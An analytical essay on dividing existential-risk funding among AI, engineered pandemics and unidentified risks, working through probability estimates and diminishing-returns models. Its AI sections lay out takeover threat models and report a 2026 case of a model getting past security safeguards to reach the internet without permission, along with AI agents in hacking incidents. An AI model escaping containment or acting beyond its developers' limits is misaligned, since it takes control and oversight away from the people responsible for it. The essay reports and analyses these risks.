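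An engineered pandemic would cause extinction only if five conditions were met. A pathogen capable of causing extinction has to be biologically possible (1%). Making it has to become feasible this century (10%), and somebody has to make and release it (20%). Then public health measures have to fail in all the major countries (10%), and medicine has to fail to produce a remedy in time (10%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.0002%.

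The estimate depends heavily on the 1% figure, which the critic defends with several arguments. If about 7,000 survivors could keep the species going, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people, directly or indirectly. The deadliest strain of Ebola kills about 90% of those it infects. Changing one property of a virus also tends to affect others. In the experiment that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, none of the six ferrets infected that way died. Anyone who wanted a pathogen that worked in every climate and population would also need to test it secretly on many people.

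A first reply is that Ord's estimate covers more than extinction. It also includes a collapse without recovery, which a disease could cause while leaving millions alive. The critic can partly answer this by pointing out that population losses of up to 90% in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica didn't end civilisation there. But those societies were part of a wider world that the epidemics had not emptied, and a global pandemic would leave no such outside world. Including such collapses raises the critic's estimate by an unknown amount, but it would have to raise it more than ten-thousandfold to reach Ord's 1 in 30.

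Multiplying the steps is also questionable, because a group clever enough to design an extinction-level pathogen would probably design it to get past quarantine and vaccines. If the last two steps have a 50% chance each instead of 10%, the result rises from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 20,000. That is still far below Ord's figure, so the disagreement is mainly about whether such a pathogen can exist and whether anyone will be able to make it.

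For AI, the critic gives a 50% chance that people build a system better than humans at essentially everything this century. The critic then multiplies this by the chances that the system can take over (10%), has a reason to (10%), and either kills everyone or keeps permanent control (10%). In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord also put the chance of building something more intelligent than humanity at about 50%, but he put the chance of then losing control of the future at 20%. The critic's last three figures multiply to 0.1%, which accounts for the whole 200-fold gap between the two estimates.

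The critic mainly argues that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Stalin and Genghis Khan were not the greatest minds of their time, and they rose by winning loyalty and taking over existing organisations. An AI without a body might struggle to do the same. It also might not try to, since people often settle for a result that is good enough, and an AI built differently from the reward-seeking programs of 2020 might too. The critic doubted that the methods of the time could cope without a clear score to aim for, but ChatGPT has since shown that they could. A body also seems less important now that people do so much business through a screen.

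Another reader redid the AI calculation, judging the system more likely to be built (80%) and much more likely to keep control once it had it (99%), but giving a single system only a 5% chance of gaining the power to take over and a 30% chance of wanting to. The result was about 1%. The reader then dropped the assumption of a single system and gave a 10% chance that many AI systems would together have the motive and the ability to seize power. That produced 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8%, close to Ord's 10%. Breaking a risk into steps is still worth doing because it shows readers where to disagree, but the same person can get 1% or 8% depending on which steps are chosen.

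The critic's figures make AI 250 times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, compared with three times as likely on Ord's figures. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the pandemic figure covers only extinction while the AI figure also covers permanent subjugation. Even so, someone persuaded by the critic has less reason to work on existential risk at all, but more reason to choose AI if they do.

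### How good is the evidence for each cause?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2014 brief to governments, went through the possible causes of extinction one at a time in his 2025 review. The evidence is best for natural hazards, and it points to very low risks. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the chance that one hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000.

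Detailed models of nuclear war give conflicting results. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. Another team expects much less smoke. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks neither nuclear war nor environmental damage is likely to kill everyone directly, though both could leave humanity less able to deal with whatever came next.

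The evidence on engineered pandemics is weaker. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and he says that robust probabilities for engineered ones aren't possible. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the risk of full extinction from a biological weapon extremely low but didn't rule it out. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's 1 in 30 as too high. However, in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They thought such bacteria could probably escape both predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, and the worst outcome is a prediction, but the warning weakens any argument that treats the death rates of known diseases such as Ebola as the limit.

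Ó hÉigeartaigh describes several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, of which loss of control leads most directly to extinction. He reports that many research leaders consider it highly unlikely, while many others have signed a public statement treating it as a priority. There is no record of similar events to check either opinion against.

Across these causes, the hazards we have better evidence about have lower estimated chances of killing everyone. Perhaps ignorance leaves room for large numbers, and the estimates for AI and engineered pathogens will shrink as people learn more, as the climate estimate did. Or perhaps the most dangerous things are new, and so have no track record. Both explanations fit what we know, but the first would justify a larger discount to the figures for AI. It would be a mistake to treat those figures as zero because they are uncertain, or to treat the ratio between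 1 in 10 and 1 in 30 as a measurement.

### Putting a number on the unforeseen

Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics, even though nobody can describe the catastrophe in question, ask a specialist about it or list the steps that would lead to it.

One way to estimate the risk from unidentified technologies is to subtract the risks from named hazards from an estimate of the total risk. The 2008 survey allows a rough calculation. Its medians for the named causes of extinction add up to about 16.6%, leaving out nuclear war because the figure for all wars already covers it. The median for the total was 19%, so a little over two percentage points remain. But medians don't add up reliably, and the named causes may overlap. The list also left out several known dangers that participants suggested themselves, such as a totalitarian world government and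 climate disasters. The remainder is too small and too uncertain to rely on heavily.

Estimating the risk from the rate at which people discover new threats is more promising. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people had discovered many of the known threats only in the last hundred years. He suggested plotting when people discovered each one to see whether new threats were running out, and he saw no particular sign that they were. Suppose, for illustration, that new technology brings three serious new dangers each century, and that each has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within that century. The combined risk is about 3%, close to Ord's figure. Both inputs are guesses, but they are easier to debate than a bare 1 in 30, because a historian could dispute the number of dangers and an engineer could dispute the chance that each causes a catastrophe.

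An estimate of unforeseen risk only makes sense relative to a particular list of named risks and the date of that list. When somebody recognises a new danger, it moves onto the list, and the estimate for unforeseen risks should fall even though the world is no safer. Estimates for named risks can fall too. In 2008, median estimates put nanotechnology weapons level with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Twelve years later, Ord grouped nanotechnology with four other dangers and gave all five together a 1 in 50 chance. A budget divided in proportion to the 2008 medians would have given nanotechnology weapons as much as AI.

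Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that technologies not yet developed "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction". But he is talking about the coming decades and centuries, while Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 covers only this century. Ó hÉigeartaigh also includes technologies that people have already imagined, such as atomically precise manufacturing, which Ord counts separately. His claim can therefore be true even if Ord's estimate is too high.

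## How should a fixed budget be split, given the risks and the returns?

To divide a budget well, a funder needs to know how much an extra dollar would lower each risk, and how quickly that effect shrinks as spending increases. A large risk doesn't always deserve a large budget, because there may be little that anyone can do about it, or plenty of people may already be working on it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

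The usual way to compare problems multiplies three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives them exact definitions, building on an earlier version by Coefficient Giving. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort on it. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets already, which determines how large a proportional increase one more dollar represents. Written out, the product is:

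good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Suppose that solving AI risk would lower existential risk by ten percentage points, that the field spends $500 million a year, and that doubling that spending would solve 1% of the problem. An extra $5 million is a 1% increase, so it would solve about 0.01% of the problem and lower existential risk by about 0.001 percentage points. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, a third of the 1 in 10 assumed here for AI, so with the same spending and tractability, the same $5 million would do a third as much good there.

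Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate. When 80,000 Hours switched from qualitative scores to the present definition, it explained in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* that doubling the effort on an easy problem might cut the damage by 10–100%, while doubling it on a slow one might achieve only another 1%. Tractability can therefore differ between problems by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics differ by a factor of three. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived a similar formula from a model in which nobody knows how much work a problem will take. For problems that need new techniques, though, the number used in the formula is usually a judgement call.

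80,000 Hours scores problems on several factors, with two points for each tenfold difference, and adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, and treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call. Ord's risk estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ about threefold, which is worth about one point. That is much too small to decide between the two problems without a large difference in tractability or neglectedness.

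The result also depends on how broadly someone defines each problem. A narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, because whoever defined it has usually picked out the promising part. Screening DNA orders, for example, could look more pressing than engineered pandemics as a whole because it is one of the better ways to reduce the risk from them. Unidentified technologies are at a disadvantage, since nobody can pick out the promising part of a danger they can't describe.

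*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider effective altruism movement give neglectedness too much weight with very little justification. Whether the critique is right depends on how quickly returns diminish. Giving neglectedness full weight means assuming that a field with half the money offers twice the return, which is true only under one particular pattern of diminishing returns.

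### Equal marginal returns

If the last dollar spent on AI lowers total risk by more than the last dollar spent on biology, a funder can do better by moving a dollar from biology to AI. The funder should keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each lowers risk by the same amount. Coefficient Giving was aiming at this when it moved money between its programmes. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which is about securing systems with limited resources, states the general result that, in the best split, every option that receives money has the same marginal benefit, and an option whose first dollar would do less than that receives nothing.

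If returns are constant, spending more in the better field never lowers its return to the level of the other, so the whole budget should go to the better field. Suppose that a million dollars spent on AI always removes 0.003 percentage points of AI risk, and a million spent on pandemics always removes 0.002 points of pandemic risk, however much people have already spent. If both risks are small, total risk falls by roughly the sum of the two reductions, so every dollar does more good in AI. The same holds if AI is better by only 1%, so a tiny change in the estimates can move the entire budget from one field to the other.

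Few people think returns are constant, because funders usually take the best opportunities first and later money goes to worse ones. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) shows this effect in a model of projects against floods, earthquakes, attacks and other emergencies. With the best choice of projects, the expected loss is $4.54 billion on a budget of $5 million, $4.50 billion on $10 million and $4.46 billion on $60 million. The second $5 million avoids $8 of loss per dollar, and the next $50 million avoids only 80 cents. These hazards are far more familiar than the ones the community works on, so the particular numbers may not carry over.

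### Logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes in *The law of logarithmic returns* that progress in a field with many different problems tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Returns diminish because each doubling of resources produces only about as much progress as the last. Going from $10 million to $20 million achieves about as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

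Cotton-Barratt gets this result by assuming that the difficulty of the problems in a field varies over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers of problems at each level, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each level takes about ten times as much work as the one before and brings about the same benefit. He also tested the case where researchers know nothing about difficulty and work on everything at once, using a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. The marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of what it had been after 200, compared with a fifth on a logarithmic curve.

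Some real-world evidence suggests that returns to research are roughly logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, although there are other possible explanations. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to scientific fields with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, which implies returns that diminish more slowly. Cotton-Barratt admits that counting good researchers is not the same as measuring progress.

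The rule can fail at the very start of a field, near its end, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others. The last may be true of AI safety, if nearly everything depends on finding a reliable way to align very capable systems. However, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected returns to work on a single problem of unknown difficulty are also roughly logarithmic. If the work needed could be anywhere from a thousand to a million researcher-years, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves the problem.

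Some measures only work above a minimum size. A vaccine programme that can afford a laboratory but no factory protects hardly anyone, so its returns increase until it can afford the factory. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely within single organisations than across whole problem areas, where it expects roughly logarithmic returns.

### What the formula gives

Under logarithmic returns, each hazard's share of the budget should equal its share of the total weight, where a hazard's weight w is its risk multiplied by its tractability. A hazard that receives x has a marginal return of w/x. The right split makes these marginal returns equal across hazards, so each x must be proportional to its w.

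Ord's figures are 0.10 for AI, 0.033 for engineered pandemics and 0.033 for unforeseen risks. If all three are equally tractable, the split is 60% to AI and 20% to each of the others. Unforeseen risks are probably harder to work on, because nobody can design a specific remedy. If they are a fifth as tractable, their weight falls to 0.0067 and the split becomes about 71% to AI, 24% to engineered pandemics and 5% to unforeseen risks.

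Returns could also diminish faster or slower than this. Suppose the marginal return on a hazard is w × x^(−η), where x is the spending on it and η measures how steeply the return falls. Doubling the spending halves the marginal return at η = 1, where returns are logarithmic, and cuts it to a quarter at η = 2. At η = 0.5, the square-root pattern that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields, doubling the spending cuts the marginal return by about 30%. Setting the marginal returns equal makes each hazard's share proportional to w^(1/η).

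| Assumption | AI | Engineered pandemics | Unidentified risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| η = 0.5, equal tractability | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| η = 1 (logarithmic), equal tractability | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| η = 1, unidentified risks a fifth as tractable | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| η = 2, equal tractability | 46% | 27% | 27% |

Someone can therefore accept all of Ord's probabilities and still defend giving AI anything from just under half the money to all of it. In the emergency-management model, the fall in returns between $5 million and $60 million fits an η of about 1.8, which would favour a more even split. AI safety is a young field, which suggests a lower η. If η differs between the hazards, the best split also depends on the size of the budget.

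Whether *Against neglectedness* is right also depends on η. Other things being equal, a field with a quarter of the money has four times the marginal return when η is 1, twice the return when η is 0.5, and sixteen times when η is 2. The critique is therefore right if returns diminish slowly (low η), but if they diminish steeply (high η), the framework gives neglectedness too little weight.

All these curves unrealistically give the first dollar an infinite return, so they always allocate some money to any hazard with a positive weight. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* instead uses a curve with a finite initial return and a ceiling on total returns. Suppose that people could remove the same fraction of each risk, and that every 50 units spent on a hazard removes 63% of its remaining removable risk. AI starts with three times the marginal return of each of the other two hazards, so the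 first 55 units go to AI alone. AI should get 70% of a budget of 100 units and 48% of a budget of 250, with the rest split equally between the other two. On this model, a small community should specialise more than a large one facing the same risks.

### The cost of getting it wrong

The weights are much less precise than they look as percentages. Ord allows for his figures being wrong by a factor of three. If his AI figure were three times too high and his pandemic figure three times too low, the logarithmic split would be 20% for AI, 60% for pandemics and 20% for unidentified technologies, instead of 60/20/20.

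With logarithmic returns, a funder facing this kind of uncertainty should average the weights. A funder who thinks the two versions equally likely should split the money 40/40/20. Uncertainty affects the split only by changing the average, so it is not by itself a reason to divide the money equally. Someone who is very unsure about AI risk, but whose average estimate is still 10%, should give AI the same share as someone who is certain of 10%.

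Moderate mistakes in the split also waste fairly little of the budget. If 60/20/20 is right, dividing the money equally does as much good as splitting a 14% smaller budget correctly. Choosing 80/10/10 instead is like losing 10% of the budget. Choosing 60/20/20 when 20/60/20 is right is worse, like losing about 36%. On this model, ranking the hazards correctly matters more than deciding whether AI should get 60% or 75%.

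Some projects help against several hazards, so they don't fit into the split. The emergency-management model selects one project partly because it would limit the damage from eleven hazards, including wildfires, dam failures and bomb attacks. Once a funder has equalised marginal returns across the three fields, an extra dollar does the same good in each. A general measure that is 40% as effective against each hazard as a specialised one then does 1.2 times as much good per dollar, because its three effects add up. Such measures should receive money first, and the formula should divide what remains.

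### What other people already fund

The best split applies to total spending, including outsiders' money, so the community can only fill the gaps that outsiders leave. Suppose outsiders spend 90 on AI, 10 on engineered pandemics and nothing on unidentified risks, and the community has 100. A 60/20/20 split of the combined 200 would be 120, 40 and 40. The community should therefore give 30 to AI, 30 to pandemics and 40 to unidentified risks. It would spend more on unidentified risks than on AI, even though it thinks AI risk is three times as large.

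Outside money should count only as far as it reduces existential risk from that hazard. If half of the 90 spent on AI goes to work that doesn't reduce this risk, such as making chatbots more polite, the useful outside spending is 45 on AI, 10 on pandemics and 0 on unidentified technologies. Adding the community's 100 brings the total to 155, so the targets are 93, 31 and 31, and the community should give 48, 21 and 31. If outsiders have already spent more than the target on one hazard, the community should give that hazard nothing and divide its budget between the others.

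Actual funding figures allow only a rough calculation. Eleven funders expected to give AI safety about $1.8 billion in 2026. At equal tractability, logarithmic returns imply a third as much for engineered pandemics, or $600 million. Work on engineered pandemics might already receive between $500 million and $5 billion, depending on how much pandemic spending is relevant. The next dollar would do slightly more good there than in AI safety at the low end of that range, but about eight times as much good in AI safety at the high end. So a good estimate of how much existing pandemic spending helps against engineered organisms might change the answer more than another survey about the risks would.

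The same calculation allocates $600 million to unidentified risks, or $120 million if they are a fifth as tractable. Actual spending is probably well below either figure, although no total is available. Taken literally, this implies that the next dollar should go to horizon scanning, but the logarithmic curve is least reliable for a field with almost no money, and a search for unknown dangers might not be able to use $120 million well.

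A small donor has an easier choice than the community does. The donation is too small to change marginal returns, so all of it should go to the field furthest below its target. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice about careers. One person can focus on only one or two problems, while a large group should spread out. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests working out the group's ideal allocation, which direction the group should move in, and where one's own comparative advantage lies. Because comparative advantage differs between people, two people could follow this advice correctly and choose different problems.

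### Surviving every risk at once

Adding up the reductions in separate risks only approximates the reduction in total risk. Humanity has to avoid every existential catastrophe to survive, so if the risks are independent, its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best split if returns are constant, meaning that each dollar adds the same amount to the chance of surviving a given risk. For each risk, s is the chance of surviving it with no extra spending, and a is the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. The split depends on the ratio s/a, which they call the risk's "complacency". A risk with a lower ratio should get more money, because it is either more dangerous or easier to reduce. When k risks receive money, the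 fraction of the budget each one gets is 1/k, plus the average complacency of the funded risks, minus its own complacency. A risk for which this result would be negative gets nothing.

If two risks have survival chances of 0.5 and 0.6, and the full budget could raise either one by 0.3, the ratios of survival chance to possible gain are 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and 0.6/0.3 = 2, which average 1.83. The first risk should get 1/2 + 1.83 − 1.67 = 2/3 of the budget, and the second should get the other third. Both survival chances then become 0.7, and the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. An equal split gives 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75%, and spending everything on the first risk gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Dividing the money works better even though each dollar's direct effect never diminishes, because reducing one risk is worth more when humanity is likelier to survive the other.

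When survival is unlikely, a small improvement against the greater risk can help more than a much larger improvement against the lesser one. Elga and colleagues compare two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 0.09 × 0.4 = 3.6%. Raising the second from 40% to 80% makes it 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2%.

To test whether people understand this, Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 American volunteers to act as the head of an organisation that works on existential risk. In the main experiment, in November 2023, 783 people each divided an imaginary $100 million between three risks, in six different problems. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money could reduce that likelihood. On average, they spread the money too evenly. They gave more to risks that were easier to reduce, but too little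 to those that humanity was least likely to survive. According to a simple rule fitted to their answers, people gave the chance of survival about a quarter of the weight that the best splits required, and the effect of spending about four-fifths.

People made much the same mistakes when the problems were presented differently. In January 2024, 797 other people saw the problems in terms of survival instead of disaster, and another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance. In the second group, 59% failed a test question, compared with about a third of those who saw the other versions, so the added information seems to have confused people. Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers show decision-makers complete ways of dividing a budget, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time.

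These results don't prove that the community spreads its money too evenly. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers say that someone should repeat the study with policymakers. They also say that constant returns are unrealistic. Dividing money evenly is often sensible when returns diminish, so the participants may have applied a good habit to a problem designed to make even splitting a mistake.

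The risks in the experiments were also far larger than Ord's. With Ord's figures, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI and about a 96.7% chance of surviving engineered pandemics. Reducing AI risk by a percentage point is then worth about 7% more than reducing pandemic risk by a point (0.967/0.9 ≈ 1.07). Allowing for this moves the logarithmic split only from 60/20/20 to about 62/19/19.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter argued that with risks of 10% or less, a funder can simply add up the reductions in risk, and that if returns are constant, all the money should go to the best option. Elga worked through survival chances of 90% and 99%, found a 10% difference in value, and agreed that the effect is modest at these levels of risk. He added that Ord makes the same point about very small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*.

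The effect is large for people who are much more pessimistic about AI than Ord. If the chance of surviving AI is only 50%, cutting AI risk by one percentage point is worth almost twice as much as cutting pandemic risk by one point, because half the time that people prevent a pandemic catastrophe, AI would cause a catastrophe anyway. This gives pessimists about AI a reason to concentrate on it beyond the size of the risk. The calculation assumes that the two risks are independent. If engineered pandemics would happen only in worlds where AI was going to cause a catastrophe anyway, preventing them would not raise humanity's chance of survival.

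### When the remaining risk is high

David Thorstad, who thinks Ord's pandemic figure is too high, extends this reasoning to later centuries. Preventing a catastrophe now is worth less if another one is likely to follow. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

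In this model, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v when the risk r is 20% per century and 0.5v when it is 2%. Higher estimates of existential risk therefore make each percentage point of reduction less valuable, although people often cite them as a reason to work on it. If the work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion, such as a tenth, its value doesn't depend on r. All the figures rise if future centuries are more valuable than this one, but high risk still reduces them.

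The main reply is that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a while and then falls to a very low level once people learn to manage powerful technology. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v in the simple model. But if the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the value falls to about 0.4v. Thorstad compares this to a person facing a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that risk for a weekend should do a great deal to stay alive, but someone who faces it for a year is very unlikely to survive whatever they do.

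*High risk, low reward* considers three reasons to expect the danger to pass quickly and finds them all weak. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained in any detail how this would lower risk a thousandfold. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology, and it assumes that societies allocate resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it probably wouldn't protect them from engineered pathogens or misaligned AI any time soon.

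*Extinction risk and longtermism* offers two further replies to Thorstad. It quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. It also suggests that even a constant risk could be much lower than people assume, citing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a common figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high.

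Beckstead's point is stronger, because the optimistic models raise the average so much. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to the short time of perils, and 90% to the simple model, should value the same cut in risk at about 1.7v, seventeen times its value under the simple model. This doesn't show that the short time of perils is likely, but the value stays low only if Thorstad's objections make that scenario very unlikely.

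This dispute matters less for dividing a budget than it seems to. Reducing either AI risk or pandemic risk by one percentage point gives humanity a better chance of the same future. If that future is shorter than people hope, both reductions are worth less by the same factor, so a 60/20/20 split would not change. The dispute mainly affects whether to work on existential risk or on something else, such as poverty.

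It could still change the split in two ways. If the long-term future counts for less, people alive today count for relatively more. That favours work on pandemics, which could prevent many deaths in outbreaks that would not threaten the species. However, some people think advanced AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this argument aside as too difficult for one paper. If it is right, work on AI could also reduce the risk in all later centuries, and AI should have more weight in the formula.

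### Why a society might avert only one catastrophe

Governments have a further difficulty, because the largest protective measures could cost a noticeable share of their resources. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society can then be right not to prevent a catastrophe, even if preventing it would be worth the cost when considered alone.

In Martin and Pindyck's example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a later date, and each would halve consumption. A society could avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both today and at that later date. It would be willing to give up 40% to avert one, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Welfare, measured so that losses hurt more as people get poorer, is −5 if the society averts neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. Averting both is better than doing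 nothing, but averting just one is best.

The second project is no longer worthwhile once the society has undertaken the first. People who have already given up 35% of their consumption feel a further cut more sharply, and the future they are protecting is less bleak once they have averted one catastrophe. They would give up at most a third of their remaining consumption to avert the second, but doing so costs 35%. In general, the second project is worthwhile only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, where B is the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K is the cost, both measured in utility. In the example, B₂/K₂ is about 1.24 and 1 + B₁ is about 1.67.

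A second danger has opposite effects in the two models. In Thorstad's, the other risks make it less valuable to remove one of them. In Martin and Pindyck's example, a society facing only one catastrophe would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it, and a second catastrophe raises this to 40%. The effects differ because Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave poorer survivors, whom another loss would hurt more, whereas extinction leaves nobody to benefit from earlier precautions.

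Martin and Pindyck's result doesn't limit how the community should spend its own money, because ordinary cost-benefit reasoning still works for a few projects that are very small compared with the economy. A budget of $1.8 billion is less than 0.002% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion, so the community can fund work on both AI and engineered pandemics without making the world noticeably poorer.

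The result becomes relevant when the community advises governments, because many small measures can add up to a large one. Martin and Pindyck imagine a long list of identical catastrophes. Averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. With the same measure of welfare as before, a society should avert only 17 of them, however long the list is. An adviser who makes a separate cost-benefit case to ministers for each measure could persuade them to adopt too many.

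## Why do many give AI the largest share?

Those who give AI the largest share argue that it has the highest estimated existential risk, that it may become dangerous within years, and that people might not recover if they lost control of it. They also argue that few people work on reducing the risk relative to its size, that laws passed early may last, and that advanced AI could raise or lower most of the other risks. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and the claim that few people work on the risk was truer in 2022 than it is now.

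### Is AI the most dangerous?

Most estimates of extinction risk put AI above engineered pandemics, but they are largely opinions, so the reasons for expecting disaster matter more than the numbers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) summarises these reasons, several of which come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it benevolent. Simple goals are easier to program than a goal like human flourishing. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system built only to count the digits of pi might cover the Earth with mines and power plants. A safe system also takes more work to build than an unsafe one, so a careless developer could finish first.

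McAleese supports the last point with nuclear fusion. People built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and still have no fusion power station. But physicists ran a controlled fission reactor in Chicago in 1942, before anyone had a bomb. The argument about goals also applies better to a system with a randomly chosen goal than to a language model, which learns a lot about human values from its training data. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that training may produce behaviour somewhat different from what developers intended, and that the difference could be disastrous in a system people can no longer stop.

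Events in 2026 support the first half of that version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. These systems acted outside the limits their developers had set, which used to be mainly a prediction. However, people noticed and were able to respond. Such incidents show that containment fails, but not how bad a failure could get, roughly as a laboratory infection shows that containment fails without showing that an extinction-level pandemic could follow.

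In the online discussion *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, Eevee (2022) objected that people had at most shown AI to be a big risk, not a bigger one than every other. One reply was that separate estimates are enough to compare risks, just as anyone who knows that a coin has two sides and a die has six can tell that flipping tails is more likely than rolling a one. Eevee answered that coins and dice have exact probabilities, whereas estimates of existential risk depend on shaky assumptions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that decades without a nuclear war put a rough limit on how likely one is, while nobody can set a similar limit for a system that doesn't exist yet. The lack of a limit allows a high estimate of AI risk but isn't evidence for one.

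The claim about recovery is stronger, at least if AI becomes much more capable than people. Greg Colbourn argued in the same discussion that an engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors, because it spreads fairly slowly and people can develop countermeasures. Unlike a pathogen, a hostile superintelligence could plan around measures meant to contain it. Colbourn thought it could wipe out humanity in minutes, though he didn't say how. The argument also assumes a system far beyond any in use today. A less capable AI that caused a disaster might leave plenty of people able to switch it off and rebuild.

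### How near is the danger?

If dangerous AI is close, work on it is more urgent than work on a hazard that will grow slowly over the century. One commenter in Eevee's discussion ranked nuclear war as the largest risk for the next three years, AI for years 4 to 20, AI and engineered pandemics equally for years 21 to 50, and unknown risks after that. The ranking is a guess, but it shows how much the order can depend on when AI arrives.

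*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly one forecast went out of date. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities partly by how long human experts need for the tasks an AI can complete. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an expert five hours. Cotra expected this task length to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released two and a half months after the earlier one scored about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. However, the 12-hour estimate is very imprecise because METR had few long tasks, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

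METR then looked at whether AI is speeding up AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this figure was also very uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

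Human researchers still direct this work and use the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, employees said that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR acknowledged that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but wasn't confident that there is none.

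Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

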